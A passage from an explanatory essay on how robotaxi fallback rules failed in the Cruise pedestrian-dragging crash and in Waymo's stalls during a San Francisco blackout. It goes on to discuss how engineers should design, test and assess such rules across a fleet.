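| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | Intermittent tracking of a pedestrian |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer | Something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | A collision on the car's side |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | This isn't an acceptable place to stop |
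| 1.83 | The car sets off to pull over | No person tracked |
| 5.8 | The car begins its final stop | A fault, because the wheel speeds disagree |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | |

Cruise's software used fixed rules to choose its response to a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the response depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car stayed where it was after some collisions and pulled out of traffic after others. The robotaxi's lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. The rules treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, which triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

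The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location and the car kept moving. According to Exponent, the failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the rule treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. That precaution was sensible, but it didn't help because the rule also required her location.

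A different fallback ended the dragging. As her body resisted the car's movement, one wheel turned more than the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff had connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. Exponent doubts that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her, but Koopman reads the report's data as showing that it could have if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

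Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that the name is misleading because it means only a stable stop, which needn't minimize risk. Cruise's cars had repeatedly blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have encouraged the company to make them clear the lane quickly. He argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help and shouldn't move until it has located everyone, including anyone who might be underneath.

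Comparing expected harms would have kept this car still, but it followed a fixed rule and moved. Suppose that blocking the lane for a minute causes 0.00001 expected deaths, while driving on with someone trapped underneath causes 0.2. Moving at once is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 20,000. The chance is far higher than that when a car has just hit an unidentified object and lost track of it.

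Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, so the chance of such a collision by then was roughly 5% to 40%. California suspended the company's driverless permit, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 vehicles. Cruise said a car running the new version would have remained stationary. NHTSA closed its investigation after Cruise had stopped operating altogether (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

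### The robotaxis that stopped and waited

A car can also do harm by staying still. In November 2025, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, it stayed there until emergency workers lifted one side of the car, and the passenger went to hospital with moderate injuries. A rule against moving after touching a person would have helped the woman in San Francisco, but it is wrong when a wheel is on someone's foot.

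A rule to stop did more widespread damage on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they proceed. The company had added these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

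More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes.

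A rule that works for years can fail in an evening if cars ask for help faster than remote workers can answer. Suppose 25 workers each answer one request a minute. At ten requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 35, the queue grows by ten cars every minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 24 minutes. These figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car. As with permitted risks, one car that pauses to ask does almost no harm, but nobody had limited the total. Stopped cars also trapped each other. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that such a jam may be hard to clear if the software and its remote helpers treat each car as independent.

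Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. That seems fair in that each car did what its designers intended, but the rule was also part of the design. Waymo has since changed it. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark junctions don't have to send a request.

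The change doesn't cover every reason for stopping. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reports. In a 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the inability to respond to them a functional insufficiency, meaning the design falls short even when nothing has broken.

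### What a side-rule needs

A rule that overrides the planner's usual calculation needs a trigger that the software can detect reliably. "After a minor collision, pull over" fails this test because the impact may hide the facts that determine whether the collision was minor. "After any contact with something that isn't a vehicle, stay still until a person has looked" is easier to apply. The rule also needs a condition for when it stops applying, so that a remote worker can quickly move a car off somebody's foot.

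Engineers need to test the fallback with the errors likely to accompany it. Ordinary driving won't provide enough evidence, because testing for a failure that happens once in 10 million miles would take about 30 million miles, six times Cruise's total. Engineers can instead create the errors in simulation, such as by reporting a frontal impact as a side impact, shifting a lane's edge on the map or hiding a person under the car. They also need to combine the errors, since a wrong impact location and a wrong map occurred together in San Francisco.

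Finally, someone has to add up the rule's effects across the fleet, including when every car follows it at once. Suppose the rule is that a car may never deliberately leave the cliff road, and that hard braking would halve the deaths. The rule then saves lives if the chance that people are ahead is below the 4.5% break-even point, and leads to more deaths if the chance is above it. Engineers could replay every emergency in which the rule made a difference and check how often people had been ahead. If they usually had been, the company would know that the rule was causing more deaths than it prevented, and would have to decide whether to keep it.
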